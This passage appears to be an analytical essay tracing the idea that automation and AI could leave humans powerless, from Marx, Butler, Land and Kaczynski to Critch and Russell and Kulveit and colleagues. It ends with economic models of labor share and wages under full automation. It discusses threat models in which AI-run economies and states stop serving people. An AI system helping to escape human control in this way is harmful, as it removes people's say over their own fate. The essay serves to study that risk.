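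Land thinks the checks on capital are failing, mainly because events speed up while deliberation doesn't, so that by the time a society has agreed that it must act, action would take too long. This argument has aged well, at least as a description of how governments try to keep up with technology, but it doesn't prove that they must fail. Land grants in "Teleoplexy" that states, large companies or intelligence agencies might alter the process or even abort it, perhaps in the name of a "friendly AI", and that a left-wing government might seize the state to disrupt it. He treats the outcome there as more open than his reputation suggests.

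Land's politics also fits poorly with his theory, since a process that nothing could stop would hardly need a political program. In 1992 he declared politics obsolete, but about two decades later he joined an authoritarian far-right movement that calls itself neoreaction. The philosopher Ray Brassier, a former student of his, has mocked the change as a slide from announcing the death of politics into old-fashioned reaction.

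Tuomas grants that Land has followed real tendencies, such as automation, but thinks Land's enthusiasm blinds him to the harm acceleration does, above all the climate crisis. He also doubts that capital has become independent of human beings to the degree Land celebrates. The internet's history gives some support to that doubt. Mackay and Avanessian note that the inhuman adventure of the 1990s texts turned into iPods, Myspace and Facebook, which people both worked for and consumed. Myspace and Facebook still needed human beings, since they depended on what users posted and looked at.

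### Beside the 2025 argument

Set next to *Gradual Disempowerment*, the two accelerationist accounts of an escape line up as follows.

| | Kulveit and colleagues | Camatte | Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets away from people | Economy, culture and state together | Capital, with the state in its service | Capital, which he equates with AI |
| What used to hold it | Reliance on human work and thought, plus voting and buying | Workers who might revolt | Governments, nations and families |
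| What drives the escape | Competition that rewards replacing people | Growth that turns workers into contented consumers | A loop between profit and technology |
| What people lose | Control, and then perhaps the means to live | Control, while goods keep coming | Everything that makes them human |
| Is it good? | No | No | He welcomes it |

Kulveit and colleagues agree with Land most about the driving force. The owner of the hammer company is subject to the loop Land describes, though Kulveit and colleagues think rules could slow it.

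They disagree about what has protected people so far. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people lose much of that protection when they stop being useful. If Land is right, protection came from governments that pushed back against the market, and usefulness had little to do with it. People could then lose their jobs and still be safe, as long as their governments stayed strong and quick enough. That is a more hopeful theory than the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, though Land would not welcome the conclusion. Choosing between the theories would require checking whether rulers treated people better where and when they needed them more.

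Camatte describes a comfortable population that controls nothing, which is relative but not absolute disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such comfort would last, but Camatte does not question the supply of goods, though he thinks pollution and shrinking natural resources push capital to move quickly.

Much of the disagreement between Land and the others is about whether the outcome is good, rather than what will happen. Land calls the process nihilistic and says it has no meaning beyond its own growth. Yet in "Teleoplexy" he speaks of "absolute but obscure improvement", and he counts intelligence among the things that improve. Someone could accept all his forecasts and still be horrified by them. To share his attitude, they would also have to believe that more intelligence is good no matter who has it or what it is for, and he asserts this more than he argues for it.

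### Accelerationists who keep people in the picture

Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams set out a left-wing version of accelerationism in their 2013 "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics". They reject what they call folk politics, the left's preference for local, direct and leaderless action, and want to take over the technology that capitalism has built. They welcome capital's shrinking need for labor. In their book *Inventing the Future* (2015), they demand full automation, a shorter working week and a basic income, so that people can live without depending on a job.

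Land dismisses the project. He says it relies on an artificial distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration, and that whatever reliably feeds acceleration will be capital by its essence. His argument is partly a matter of definition. If "capital" means anything that feeds acceleration, then a publicly owned, fully automated factory is capital too, and calling it capital doesn't settle whether the factory could pay for a basic income.

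A better objection is that sharing profit slows growth. If the bakery's owner gives half of her profit to the people she has replaced, $s$ falls from 1 to 0.5 and profit grows by 25 percent a year instead of 50. A society that shares the proceeds would tend to fall behind one that doesn't, though a country, unlike a bakery, can usually survive slower growth.

Left accelerationists have a more awkward problem with leverage. Patricia Reed, writing in the anthology that Mackay and Avanessian edited, complains that the manifesto leaves out the people, so it is never clear who is supposed to do the accelerating. In Emerson's terms, workers who call for full automation are asking employers to stop needing the one thing workers can withhold, their labor. They would need to secure the basic income before automation, or find some other leverage over the machines' owners. Camatte had seen no way out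 in this direction, writing that demanding the abolition of labor remains on capital's terrain just as much as praising labor does.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is at the opposite political pole. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" for the combined force of markets and technology, and says this machine works for human beings and may be the most pro-human thing there is. Like Land, he sees attempts to slow it as the enemy, including the precautionary principle. But he makes the opposite forecast about labor. He says technology increases the need for human work and raises wages, and that the number of jobs can grow forever because people's wants are infinite. He opposes a basic income because he believes people are meant to be useful.

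Andreessen's optimistic version of the argument therefore depends on people staying necessary, so it unexpectedly supports the dependence premise. He doesn't explain why the wealth would still reach most people if they stopped being useful, because he thinks they will stay useful. His reason is that human wants have no limit. That may well be true, but it concerns how much work there will be, not whether people or machines will do it.

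## Who stated the mechanism first

Neither Andreessen nor Land asks what people's usefulness has won them. The mechanism that worries Kulveit and colleagues has three parts, and a writer can believe one without the others:

- *Replacement*: owners of capital keep trying to produce with fewer workers.
- *Self-sufficiency*: production could go on, and keep growing, with no workers at all.
- *Dependence*: institutions treat people well because they need them, so people lose that treatment once machines take their place.

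The dependence claim consists of the dependence premise and its consequence. Different writers made the three claims at different times, and some who made one denied another.

### Marx's notebooks

Marx stated the replacement claim in 1858 in *The Fragment on Machines*. The passage is part of the *Grundrisse*, notebooks that he never published and that Soviet editors first printed in 1939. According to *Marx against Marx*, a critical reading of the passage, the translator Renato Solmi coined its title for an Italian version in the journal *Quaderni Rossi* in 1964.

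Marx calls "the greatest possible negation of necessary labour" the "necessary tendency of capital". By necessary labor he means the part of the working day in which workers produce the equivalent of what they live on. If that takes six hours of a twelve-hour day, the employer gets the other six unpaid. If machines then halve the labor needed to make what workers live on, necessary labor falls to three hours and the employer gets nine.

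In Marx's account, the owner wants to pay for less labor but still use a great deal of it. Marx writes that capital cuts the work in each object "to realize a maximum of labour in the maximum number of such objects". He also thinks manufacturers bring in machines where workers are plentiful, not where they are scarce. First the division of labor breaks the workers' craft into simple motions, and then "a mechanism can step into their places".

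Marx denies the self-sufficiency claim. He expects machines to do most of the production, with the worker standing beside them as "watchman and regulator", but he distinguishes them from capital. Machines would stay useful in a society without capitalists, while capital needs profit, which in his theory comes from unpaid labor. He rejects as absurd the claim by the Earl of Lauderdale, a Scottish economist of the previous generation, that machinery is a source of value in its own right. When labor shrinks far enough, Marx writes, "production based on exchange value breaks down", and the workers take over what they have built and share the free time.

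Marx's notes don't discuss how dependence on human labor makes economies and states serve people. He remarks that the worker "appears as superfluous" wherever capital has no use for what he does, but doesn't ask what will become of the worker. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Marx describes a time when human work stops being the main source of wealth, but he expects it to bring liberation. His hope has the same weakness as the left accelerationists' program, since the workers would have to seize the factories just when they had lost most of their leverage.

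Some readers take the passage for a theory of how capitalism will collapse. Heinrich (2013), in *The ‘Fragment on Machines’*, argues that the passage reflects a misconception that Marx overcame in *Capital*. Even if Heinrich is right, Marx continued to believe that only labor creates new value, so he would still have denied that capital could exist without workers.

### Butler's satire

Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published "Darwin among the Machines" in the Christchurch *Press* on June 13, 1863. He later developed the article into part of his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), which describes a country that has destroyed its more advanced machines. The narrator translates *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise that persuaded the country's people to destroy them.

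Mackay and Avanessian write that Butler "develops Marx's extrapolations". The comparison must be their own, because Butler died in 1902, decades before Marx's notebooks were published.

The writer of the treatise fears "the extraordinary rapidity with which" machines "are becoming something very different", not any machine that already exists. He says little about owners replacing workers. He sees a growing number of stokers, miners and coal merchants serving machines, and thinks more people may serve machines than serve other people. But he does describe the competitive pressure that is central to *Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that machines can't struggle against one another, so they get people to do it for them, and that anyone who neglects to improve his machines is "left behind in the race of competition".

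He goes back and forth on whether machines could become self-sufficient. When one locomotive whistles and another gives way, a driver still has to hear the signal, but he thinks a day may come when no driver is needed to hear it. A spade is powered by the food its digger eats, while a steam engine already burns its own fuel. Yet he mostly expects machines to keep needing people, as red clover needs bumblebees to reproduce.

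Butler comes close to the dependence claim. In the treatise, as long as man does his duty by the machines, "all goes well with him", and if he fails he will suffer "and perhaps die". Butler is more explicit in the 1863 article, where he supposes that "the machines will treat us kindly, for their existence is as dependent upon ours" as ours is on the animals we keep. This is the dependence premise, with machines in place of employers and governments. Butler doesn't ask how the machines would treat people if they stopped needing them. The treatise is also satire, and he has another Erewhonian reply that machines are only extra limbs.

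### Tronti and Leontief

The Italian Marxist Mario Tronti made the replacement claim in a new form in the 1960s. In "Lenin in England" (1964), he argued that Marxists had been wrong to put capitalist development first and the workers' struggle second. In "The Strategy of Refusal" (1965), he added that the capitalist class had been "in fact subordinate to the working class" from its birth, because it can do nothing unless workers agree to work. He read the history of capitalism as a series of attempts by owners to free themselves from this dependence on workers.

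Tronti's owners therefore have a reason to replace workers even when it saves no wages, which is to remove the workers' leverage. The mine operators of 1902 would have had this reason to buy a machine that cost exactly as much as the men it replaced, since the machine couldn't join a union.

But Tronti thought the attempts could never fully succeed, because capital without workers would no longer be capital. He also made only half of the dependence claim, that workers win things because owners need them. He didn't discuss what would happen to workers if owners stopped needing them, which he considered impossible.

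In 1983 the Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief wrote that the role of humans as the most important factor of production "is bound to diminish", as the role of horses in farming had diminished and then disappeared when tractors came. Leontief studied how industries supply one another, and his forecast comes close to describing an economy that can run without human labor. The comparison also suggests that people are provided for because their labor is useful, since farmers fed horses in order to use them and got rid of most of them once they had tractors. Leontief didn't draw that conclusion. He wanted governments to support people's incomes and spread the remaining work around, so he evidently assumed they would still care to. People can also defend themselves in ways horses can't, such as by voting or rioting.

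### Superfluous people

Of the writers discussed here, Theodore Kaczynski was the first to describe human rulers who no longer need the people they rule. Kaczynski, a former mathematician, killed three people with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995. The *Washington Post* printed his manifesto in September 1995 in the hope that he would stop. In paragraph 174, he supposes that humans keep control of the machines, but that only a tiny elite has that control. In that case, he writes, "because human work will no longer be necessary the masses will be superfluous".

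Kaczynski describes three things an elite might do once it no longer needs the masses. A ruthless elite might exterminate them, a humane one might persuade them to have fewer children until they died out, and one made up of soft-hearted liberals might look after everyone, provide wholesome hobbies and give treatment to anyone who was dissatisfied. So on his account, people lose their protection when they are no longer needed, and what happens next depends on the character of those in charge. This resembles Amodei's idea that the need for people is a backstop. In all three cases, though, people have lost any say in what happens to them, and Kaczynski compares even the well-kept ones to domestic animals.

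The paragraph before it resembles *Gradual Disempowerment* even more closely. There, Kaczynski says people could drift into depending on machines until they had no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions, even if people never deliberately handed over power and the machines never seized it.

Peter Frase, an editor at the American socialist magazine *Jacobin*, gave the reason Kaczynski left out. In his essay "Four Futures" (2011), he assumes that machines can do nearly all the work, then asks whether goods will be plentiful or scarce and whether society will be equal or hierarchical. In the worst combination, scarcity with hierarchy, automation makes most people "superfluous from the standpoint of the ruling elite". Frase contrasts this with ordinary capitalism, in which owners and workers have opposed interests but need each other. He quotes the claim in the union song "Solidarity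 Forever" that no wheel can turn without the workers, and observes that robots would make it untrue.

Frase calls this future exterminism, but he doesn't regard killing as inevitable. The rich could also buy the poor off, at least for a time, because the poor would still be dangerous if nobody needed their labor. So he sees the need for workers as only one of the restraints on the powerful.

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari brought the claim to a mass audience in *Homo Deus*, published in Hebrew in 2015 and in English in 2016. He predicts that people may lose their economic and military usefulness, and that "the economic and political system will stop attaching much value to them". He argues that liberal ideas spread partly because modern armies and factories needed everybody, and that governments built health services for the masses for a similar reason. One objection is that other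 things, such as religion, literacy and wealth, changed at the same time.

### Companies that no longer need customers

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogs about philosophy and politics, stated the mechanism a year before Harari, in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). He uses Moloch, the name of an ancient god, for any competition that forces people to give up what they care about to keep up. He says such competition has stayed bearable partly because companies win by satisfying customers and politicians win by satisfying voters. But he expects robots to undo this as they overtake more and more people at work. He writes that those who fall behind "have no value to contribute as workers", and since they would also lack money, they would have no value as customers either, which would eventually be true of everyone.

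All three claims are there, at least for the economy. Competing firms replace people, the firms can carry on without them, and the market stops serving people because it no longer needs their work or their money. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes the same argument with its coffee example about ten years later.

The AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell describe something similar in a 2023 classification of large-scale risks from AI. In their story, companies automate to work faster, then prefer to deal with other fully automated companies because those deals close faster. The companies eventually form a closed loop, which Critch and Russell call a production web, with "no production- or consumption-driven incentive to protect human well-being". Kulveit and colleagues quote this at length and say that one of Critch and Russell's categories matches their own.

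### Elites that no longer need democracy

Harari wrote about politics mostly in general terms. Garfinkel (2021) worked out a mechanism in *Is democracy a fad?*, using a theory from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In their theory, elites resist democracy because it means giving up power, but they resist less when they have little fear of what voters would do or when a revolt becomes a greater threat.

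Industrialization reduced what the rich could lose from democracy and made it easier for ordinary people to press for it. Land is easy to divide, so a landlord faces ruin if the poor vote to redistribute it. A factory is harder to break up, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. He may even gain from some of what voters want, such as public schools. Crowds also gather more easily in cities, conscript armies arm ordinary men, and a stoppage in one industry spreads to others.

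Garfinkel thinks full automation would reverse most of this. Most people would live on welfare payments and a few on their investments, so voters would have more reason to demand redistribution, and the rich would gain nothing from educating everyone else. Strikes and draft resistance would be useless, and machines might put down riots. The resources and freedoms of ordinary people would "simply have no connection to economic growth".

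He cautions that theories of democratization are very hard to confirm and that this one leaves out culture. If he had to bet, he would bet against democracy, partly for a reason unrelated to labor. States have existed for about five thousand years and most have been dictatorships, so two centuries of democracy may be a passing trend. He would be fairly pessimistic even if the dependence claim were false.

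Others had already argued that automation threatens democracy. In 2016, The National Interest's *When the Robots Rise* predicted that inequality would "undermine elites' support for democracy", because the rich would have too much to lose from policies that helped the poor. Garfinkel likewise explains why elites would want to end democracy, but he also explains why nobody could stop them.

A blogger who writes as L Rudolf L published the last of these texts, "By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI", on December 28, 2024, a month before *Gradual Disempowerment*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly any mental work as well as a person. He argues that money has never reliably bought talent, because talented people are hard to find and have plans of their own. If AI does the work instead, money can buy results directly, and people who start without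 it lose their main way of rising. He adds that there will be "no more incentive for states, companies, or other institutions to care about humans". He later developed the argument about states with Luke Drago in *The Intelligence Curse*.

"No more incentive" is too strong, since a government might still fear riots or want a good reputation abroad.

### Who said what

The table shows how each author treats the three claims. "Assumed" means that the author starts from the premise that machines will replace people.

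| Date | Author | Owners try to replace workers | Production could do without people | Good treatment rests on need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1858 | Marx | Yes, though they want more labor in total | No | Not stated |
| 1863–72 | Butler | Not stated | Perhaps one day | Yes, with machines as the masters |
| 1964–65 | Tronti | Yes, to escape the workers' power | No | Half: need gives workers power |
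| 1972 | Deleuze and Guattari | Yes, where it pays | No | Not stated |
| 1973 | Camatte | Yes | No | Not stated |
| 1983 | Leontief | Assumed | Very nearly | Not stated |
| 1993–2017 | Land | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| 1995 | Kaczynski | Assumed | Yes | Partly: it then depends on the elite |
| 2011 | Frase | Assumed | Yes | Yes, under scarcity and hierarchy |
| 2014 | Alexander | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the economy |
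| 2015 | Harari | Assumed | Yes | Yes, for economy and politics |
| 2021 | Garfinkel | Assumed | Yes | Yes, for democracy |
| 2023 | Critch and Russell | Yes | Yes | Yes, for companies |
| 2024 | L Rudolf L | Yes | Yes | Yes, for all institutions |
| 2025 | Kulveit and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, for economy, state and culture |

Marx has the best claim to being the first to describe the replacement of workers by machines as a law that owners have to obey. Others had noticed the replacement before him. In his notes he credits Lauderdale with the view that machinery takes labor's place, and by then workers had been smashing machines for decades.

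The idea of self-sufficiency predates every author in the table, if we count a joke by the Swiss economist Sismondi. In 1819 he mocked fellow economists who seemed to care only about output by imagining the king of England alone on his island, turning a crank while automata produced everything the country used to make. Butler later treated this as a possibility worth worrying about, and Land predicted it. None of them showed that it could happen. Leontief came closest to offering evidence, but it was about horses rather than human workers.

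Several writers share the credit for the idea of dependence. Butler stated the premise in 1863. Kaczynski was the first in the table to apply it to human rulers who control machines, and Frase gave the reason, that owners and workers had needed each other. Harari extended it from a ruling class to political and economic systems in general. Someone may well have done any of this earlier, because the idea is not hard to think of.

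Alexander is the earliest in the table to make all three claims in one place. Kulveit and colleagues' main contribution was to combine explicit control, implicit alignment and the spread of problems between systems into a single account, and to extend it to culture. They don't claim more than this, and say they are generalizing earlier work that studied such systems in isolation.

### Did the idea travel?

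Some of the links between these authors are well documented. Tronti had helped found *Quaderni Rossi*, the journal that printed Solmi's translation of Marx. According to Mackay and Avanessian, Butler inspired Deleuze and Guattari, whom Land read closely. But the two editors acknowledge that they are constructing an ancestry. They find "only incomplete continuities" between one episode of accelerationism and the next, and say that someone else could have chosen other texts.

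Kaczynski's argument reached technologists through the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who quoted him in a 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The quotation disturbed Bill Joy, a founder of Sun Microsystems. In a passage reprinted in Kaczynski's *Technological Slavery*, Joy admitted, "I saw some merit in the reasoning". He began handing friends the book and watching their reactions when they learned who had written the words. Technologists therefore knew the argument by 2000, but few would have wanted to cite Kaczynski.

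The bibliography of *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't list Marx, Butler, Tronti, Camatte, Deleuze and Guattari, Leontief, Land, Kaczynski or Frase. It also omits *Homo Deus*, Garfinkel's essay and any work by L Rudolf L. These omissions don't prove that the missing works had no influence, since an author can absorb an idea without remembering where it came from, and *Homo Deus* was a worldwide bestseller. But the works that Kulveit and colleagues do cite would have been enough to build the argument from.

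For the economy, they had earlier work by Critch and Russell and by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who had considered AI competing with people until people could no longer afford necessities. For the state, they had political scientists and historians such as Margaret Levi and Charles Tilly, who studied how rulers raise money and armies, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani, who wrote about *rentier states*, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxes. These scholars reached a version of the dependence claim by studying taxes and wars, without considering machines. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), also on the list, compares workers with horses, as Leontief did.

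Kulveit and colleagues don't discuss Garfinkel's 2021 essay, but they do discuss a 2024 article on how competition shapes states, which he wrote with Morgan MacInnes and Allan Dafoe. The article warns that a seemingly beneficial technology can make people worse off by "improving the competitiveness of inegalitarian state forms". In this account, states depend on people to survive against rivals, whereas in the 2021 essay the dependence came from bargaining between classes.

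L Rudolf L and Kulveit and colleagues seem to have reached the idea independently at about the same time. L Rudolf L's essay came out four weeks before their paper, too late to have shaped a work of that length. But Kulveit and colleagues knew of the debate it started, and they cite an essay that Beren Millidge posted on the forum LessWrong because of the discussion there. Millidge argued that owning capital wouldn't protect people either. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which was rich when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Kulveit and colleagues accessed his post on January 23, 2025, a few days before they published.

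That leaves the accelerationists. Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" discusses Land, reads him as telling people to submit to the forces that grind them down, and rejects this. Kulveit and colleagues don't cite that essay, but they do cite Alexander's later "Ascended Economy" (2016), about automated companies that trade with one another and need no people. Alexander says in an opening note that Land inspired the later essay, though he may have misread Land. The picture of an economy that sustains itself therefore reached the 2025 paper from Land through Alexander. The claim that people were safe because they were useful can't have come from Land, because he thought governments had protected them.

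## Whether production can go on without workers

An economy that sustains itself without people, which Land imagined and Alexander feared, may not be possible. Marxists have long argued that it isn't, at least as a form of capitalism. If only human work creates new value, as Marx held, then owners who got rid of all their workers would also lose their profits.

### Why profit might need people

Marx measured a product's value by the hours of labor that people normally need to make it. Cosmonaut's *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (2021) argues that trade alone can't make an economy grow, because when a trader buys low and sells high, somebody else loses. In Marx's theory, profit and growth come from the unpaid part of the working day. Machines let people make more in an hour, but in this theory they only pass on the value that went into building them.

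In the bakery that illustrated Land's loop, profit was highest when the wage bill reached zero. Marx's accounting, which uses hours of labor instead of dollars, gives the opposite result. Suppose a batch of bread is worth 100 hours. Flour and wear on the ovens account for 40 of those hours, worked earlier by other people. The bakers add 60, and their wages buy goods that took 30 hours to make. The owner lays out 70 and sells for 100, a profit of 43 percent. With better ovens, a larger batch worth 100 hours might contain 90 hours of earlier work and only 10 of baking. If the bakers still get half of what they add, the owner lays out 95 and sells for 100, a profit of about 5 percent. With no bakers, the owner lays out 100 and sells for 100, so there is no profit.

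Owners automate anyway, because the first bakery with new ovens can sell at the price its slower rivals set, and it keeps that advantage until they buy the same ovens. The objection therefore applies to a whole economy, not a single firm, since one robot bakery could do very well in a town full of human bakers.

Socialist Studies' *The Night Shift* applies the theory to robots, following the media scholar Atle Mikkola Kjøsen's paper "Do Androids Dream of Surplus Value?". Under the theory, even the most sophisticated robots count as "dead labor", work that people did in the past. If self-replicating robots did all the necessary work, there would be no surplus value, and "you would not have capitalism".

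But production could still go on without workers. People who owned robots that grew wheat and made bread could eat the bread, trade it with other owners or give it away. Whether to call this capitalism matters to Land, who expects capital itself to keep growing, but much less to Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument requires only that production can continue. The Marxist theory also gives reason to worry about the transition. Nesbitt (2017), in *Marx after Marxism*, argues that automation reduces living labor's capacity to produce surplus value, and that this leaves a growing number of superfluous people on "a planet of slums".

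### Noys against Land

Benjamin Noys (2014), the critic who gave accelerationism its name and opposes it, uses Marx's theory to argue against Land in *Malign Velocities*. He applies Marx's phrase "moving contradiction" to labor, which is "both source of value, and squeezed out by the machine". Land would resolve the contradiction by fusing the worker with the machine, so that labor gets faster with every computer upgrade. Noys replies that this is no solution. On Marx's theory, if the cyborg is still a worker, owners still depend on someone who can resist, and if it has become a machine, it adds no new value.

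Noys also doubts that the machines were ever as dynamic as Land believed. Land's theory drew on the boom of the 1990s, which ended when the dot-com bubble burst in March 2000. Noys writes that accelerationists failed to grasp a future of crash and crisis. He also mentions black radicals in Detroit's car industry, who said in the 1970s that what managers called automation was often just the old production line running faster under unsafe conditions. Their account is a good reason to check any claim that machines have replaced people. But slow growth and exaggerated claims up to 2014 are weak evidence of what later machines can do.

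Kjøsen returned to the question in *Inhuman Power* (2019), written with Nick Dyer-Witheford and James Steinhoff. In the introduction, they call AI "the power of autonomous capital" and treat it as the last stage of what the young Marx feared in 1844, when he wrote that "an inhuman power rules over everything". In the third chapter, they consider whether a machine with general intelligence could itself count as labor. If it could, profit might survive the disappearance of human workers, and the Marxist objection to Land would fail.

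Khreiche (2020) reports in a book review that the book uses animal studies and machine learning to question Marx's assumptions about what is special to human beings. One example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, apparently by playing creatively. The book concludes that general AI, if it came, might make humanity look like "outdated hardware unsuitable for running the inverted world of capital".

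Workers' need for wages probably matters more than their creativity, though. In Marx's theory, workers are profitable because they need wages to live and therefore sell their time for less than it brings in. An owner buys a machine instead of paying it wages, so it isn't obvious which part of its day would count as unpaid. A defender of *Inhuman Power* could answer that this only shows how much the theory depends on assumptions about human workers.

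### One formula, four economies

Most economists don't trace profit to human labor, so they can ask directly how much an economy would produce without it. A common formula for output is

$$Y = \left[aK^{r} + (1-a)L^{r}\right]^{1/r}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital, $L$ is labor, and $a$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of capital. The number $r$, which can't be more than 1, describes how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the *elasticity of substitution*:

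$$\sigma = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

If labor becomes 1 percent more expensive compared with capital, firms raise the amount of capital they use per worker by $\sigma$ percent.

With no workers, $L$ is zero. If $r$ is above 0, which means an elasticity above 1, the labor term disappears and output is $a^{1/r}K$. Output is lower than with workers, but it can grow as long as capital grows. If $r$ is below 0, output goes to zero no matter how much capital there is. The same happens at $r = 0$, where the formula becomes $Y = K^{a}L^{1-a}$.

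With $a = 0.4$, $L = 1$ and $K = 1$, output is 1 whatever $r$ is, workers receive 60 percent of it, and the wage is 0.6. If capital rises to 100 and $r = 0.5$, the capital term is $0.4 \times \sqrt{100} = 4$ and the labor term is 0.6, so output is $4.6^2 = 21.16$. Workers then receive $0.6/4.6$ of output, or 13 percent, and the wage is 2.76. The table shows the same calculation for other values of $r$, along with how much output would be lost if all workers went on strike.

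| $r$ | Elasticity | Output | Labor share | Wage | Output lost if everyone stopped work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.66 | 99% | 1.64 | 100% |
| 0 | 1 | 6.31 | 60% | 3.79 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 21.16 | 13% | 2.76 | 24% |
| 1 | Infinite | 40.60 | 1.5% | 0.60 | 1.5% |

Losing share, losing wages and losing leverage are different things. With $r = 0.5$, workers lose most of their share of output, ending with 13 percent, but earn more than four times as much as before. With $r = -1$, they receive nearly everything the economy makes but earn less, because it makes so little.

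Workers lose leverage as capital grows, even though their wages rise. With $r = 0.5$, a general strike would cut output by 84 percent when capital is 1 and by 24 percent when capital is 100. In the second case, the owners' income would fall by only 13 percent, because they would stop paying wages. If capital reached 10,000, the wage would be about 40 times its starting level, and a general strike would cut output by 3 percent. These workers would be rich but have almost no power, at least as workers. This is the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and it can happen without anyone's pay falling.

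A single national figure can also hide a small group's leverage. The anthracite miners of 1902 earned a tiny fraction of American income, but they could leave cities without heat by striking.

Wages don't fall in the table because more capital never lowers pay in this formula. At worst, when machines are perfect substitutes for workers, the wage stays the same. Wages can fall only if machines take over work that only people could do before, which changes the formula.

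### Wages that rise and then collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates an economy made up of many tasks, in which machines gradually learn to do more of them. Displaced workers move into the remaining tasks, and the crowding pushes pay down. Meanwhile, owners keep building up capital, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable and pushes pay up. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarizes the simulations, calls this a race between automation and capital accumulation.

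The results depend on who is ahead in the race:

- If automation continues at roughly its past pace, output grows by about 2 percent a year and total wages rise nearly in step with the returns to capital.
- If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages grow slightly at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Output ends up growing by 18 percent a year, fast enough to double in a little over four years.
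- If it takes only five years, the collapse comes after about three.
- If machines take over a large batch of tasks quickly and then progress slows, wages collapse but later recover, as capital catches up.

After wages collapse, a unit of labor earns the same as a unit of capital because either can do the job. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* points out that wages could therefore fall this far even if machines never learned to do everything.

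The economists chose the 20 years and the five years as inputs, so the simulations don't predict when any of this will happen. The order of events may matter more. If pay keeps rising until shortly before it drops, most workers would see no need for a tax on machines while they still had the leverage to win one.

### Tasks that stay bottlenecks

The collapse depends on machines becoming able to do nearly all the tasks that matter, and some economists doubt that they will. Suppose building a house takes ten equally long steps, and machines learn to do nine of them instantly and almost for free. Builders could then finish at most ten times as many houses, because somebody still has to do the last step by hand. Most of the price of a house would go to the people doing that step.

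"Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, works this out for a whole economy. If tasks can't easily replace one another, the automated ones become so cheap that they make up a shrinking part of spending, and the tasks that are hard to automate hold back growth. Labor can then keep a large share of income even when machines do most of the tasks. This case resembles the row with $r = -1$ in the table. The people who did the last tasks would have enormous leverage.

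This protects people only while machines can't do the last step. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, examines what happens afterwards. He assumes that AGI makes it possible to do any kind of work with enough computing power, or *compute*, and that compute keeps growing without limit. Some tasks may still not be worth automating because of the compute they would use.

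Restrepo calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy can keep growing only when the amount of that work increases or its price rises without limit. His examples include food, energy, science, logistics and policing. Other work is *supplementary*, meaning that growth can continue even if the amount stays fixed. His suggested examples are crafts, hospitality, judging court cases and possibly academic economics. In the long run, compute does some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did one kind, its output would stay fixed while everything else grew, so it would be worth moving some compute there.

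When all work is of the bottleneck kind, output in his model becomes a simple sum:

$$Y = A\,(Q + H)$$

$Q$ is the amount of compute, $H$ is the compute it would take to replace everyone's work, and $A$ is the output from one unit of compute. Because compute grows and the human contribution doesn't, labor's share, which is at most $H/(Q+H)$, shrinks toward zero. This is much the same as the last row of the table, where people and machines are perfect substitutes.

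Wages don't go to zero when compute can replace workers. If an accountant's yearly work would take $20,000 of compute to replace, an employer will pay her up to $20,000. The compute keeps its price because it has other uses. People in supplementary jobs that haven't been automated earn less than the compute to replace them would cost; otherwise employers would automate those jobs too.

Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people used to, they would produce as much as they did before AGI. If that were more than they earn outside the zone, the economy could have raised its output by sending them there, which contradicts the assumption that competitive markets already use everyone efficiently. So the group must earn at least its old pay outside the zone.

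Restrepo's argument seems to contradict the collapse that Korinek and Suh describe, but the two have different starting points. Restrepo compares the outcome with an economy that uses people and no compute. He concedes that his argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, because people working without compute would have to compete for them with the rest of the economy. Today's workers use land, power stations and trucks, and they would probably do much worse if they had to bid against data centers for electricity. Kulveit and colleagues think people could end up poor in a rich economy in the same way.

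Restrepo argues that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and the returns on land and other scarce inputs, taken together, would still rise. But a combined rise is reassuring only to people who own some land.

By his own numbers, the share also wouldn't vanish soon. He uses a 2023 estimate that puts the world's computing capacity at about $10^{21}$ operations a second. Eight billion brains, at the lowest figure he uses for a brain, have about 8,000 times that capacity. His argument depends on how far compute could grow, for which he cites an estimate of $10^{54}$.

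The path to this future depends on whether compute or know-how is scarce. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout, though some groups' wages fall for a while. If compute is plentiful and only know-how is missing, each breakthrough can suddenly cut a profession's wages. A group might earn a large premium until its last task is automated.

Restrepo's conclusion is about workers' leverage more than their pay. He writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". He proposes a universal income or treating compute as a public resource like land. Workers in his model might well live comfortably, but they have no way to insist on either policy.

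### The labor share so far

It's hard to see much of this in American statistics yet. Workers' share of income looks less steady in official figures than in the account by Kulveit and colleagues, who describe a century at around 60 percent. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the share for businesses outside farming at a little over 60 percent for most of the second half of the twentieth century and about 55 percent in the first half of the 2020s. Most of the fall came after 2000.

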